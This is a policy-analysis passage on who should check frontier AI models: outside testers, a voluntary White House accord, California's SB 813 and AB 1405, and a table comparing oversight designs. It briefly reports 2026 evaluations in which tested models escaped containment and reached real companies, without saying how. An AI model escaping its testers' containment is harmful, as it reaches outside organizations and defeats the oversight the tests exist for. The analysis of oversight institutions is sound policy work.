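Moving a test from an AI developer to a specialist firm or a government laboratory doesn't guarantee that the testers will contain the model properly. Irregular, a private security firm, helped run some of the 2026 evaluations in which AI models reached real companies. Developers' own tests and those of the UK's AI Security Institute went wrong in similar ways that year.

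Each additional tester also creates another place where a dangerous model could escape. Suppose each organization that runs hacking tests has a 5% chance a year of letting a model reach an outside company. With five independent organizations, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 23%. The theory of second judges leaves out this risk because its judges can only say yes or no.

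Testers could reduce the danger by sharing one well-protected facility, although a fault there would then affect all of them. Somebody also has to check the testers' security. California will have to consider cybersecurity lapses in its procedures for suspending verifiers, so a firm could lose its official status after an escape. It could still test models for any developer that hired it, because SB 813 doesn't require developers to use designated verifiers.

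### A voluntary promise

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves the most up to the companies. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. NPR reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can choose a friendly auditor, limit what the auditor sees and release a model against the auditor's advice.

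Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing," according to CNBC. Critics compared the companies' role in writing the rules to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Amodei welcomed the accord but doesn't think it is enough. He argues that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If each of the six companies independently had a 90% chance of keeping its promises for a year, there would be only about a 53% chance that all six did.

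Supporters can reply that the companies could start immediately, while a bill might take Congress years. A company that has publicly promised an outside audit would also be embarrassed to refuse one. But embarrassment only discourages failures the public is likely to hear about, and a company that controls its auditor's access has a good deal of influence over which failures become public.

### Comparing the designs

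The table describes each design as its supporters proposed it or as it stood in late 2026. Amodei's plan includes embedded evaluators, but the table lists the current voluntary arrangement separately.

| Design | Who appoints the checker | Who pays it | What it can see | What it can stop | Who reviews its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency (Amodei) | The government | Probably Congress | Risk assessments, test results and internal work | Training, internal use and release | Depends on the administrative process; normally a court |
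| FINRA-style body (Hassabis) | A board that includes outside experts | Mostly the industry | Models, up to 30 days before release | Little while it is voluntary; it could later coordinate a slowdown | A federal supervisor |
| Regulatory market (Hadfield and Clark) | The government licenses it and the developer hires it | The developer | Whatever the license requires | Whatever the license allows | The licensing agency |
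| California's verifiers and auditors (SB 813 and AB 1405) | The state designates or registers it and the developer hires it | Usually the developer | What the developer agrees to show | Nothing | The state, which can suspend or remove it |
| Embedded evaluators (voluntary) | The developer | Unsettled | Much of the company's internal work, but less than an employee | Nothing | Nobody with legal authority |
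| White House Accord | The developer | Probably the developer | What the developer agrees to show | Nothing | Nobody with legal authority |

### What a statute could fix

A statute could correct most of the weak answers in the table. It could require an official to assign auditors and pay them from a compulsory fee. It could also give auditors a right to see what they need and require them to send their reports to the state as well as the company. Finally, it could make the agency publish its reasons and let developers and evaluators appeal to a court.

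The designs could also work together. Embedded evaluators could gather the evidence, an agency could decide whether to block a model, and a judge could review the decision. Evaluators could report an agency that ignored their findings, and the agency could revoke the license of an evaluator that hid findings.

Amodei's plan would keep two further checks outside the federal agency. InfoCom reports that states could pass stricter rules, and that a company that complied with the new law could still be liable for harm. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. If the agency were captured, a state attorney general or an injured customer could still sue a developer.

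A law can't quickly create more people who understand frontier models. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will join them. In a few months, one developer can therefore reassign about as many experts as Pour Demain hoped the EU's AI Office would have for supervising such models by 2030.

Conflict-of-interest rules can worsen the shortage. Suppose 300 people in a country can properly examine a frontier model, but 200 work for developers and 60 of the other 100 left a developer within the past year. A law that barred people from examining any model for a year after leaving a developer would leave only 40 available. A narrower rule would bar them only from examining their former employer's models, so most of the 60 could still examine other companies' models. AB 1405 is narrower still.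 It bars people for a year only from auditing work they were materially involved in at their former employer.

Banning auditors from joining a developer after an audit discourages experts from becoming auditors. A government could pay them during the waiting period, which would cost little compared with what a developer might gain from a lenient report. It could also train new examiners, but they would need several years to become useful, and developers would try to hire the best of them.

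The small pool of experts also makes the checkers' judgments less independent. If a government agency, a FINRA-style body and several private evaluators all recruit from the same few hundred people, their staff will have learned similar methods and may miss the same dangers. Dividing those people among many organizations could also leave each one too weak to challenge a developer. Until there are more experts, a government would probably do better to build one or two well-staffed testing bodies than to license a dozen small ones. It would probably also do better to give their findings to courts and legislators who don't depend on the industry for their next job.
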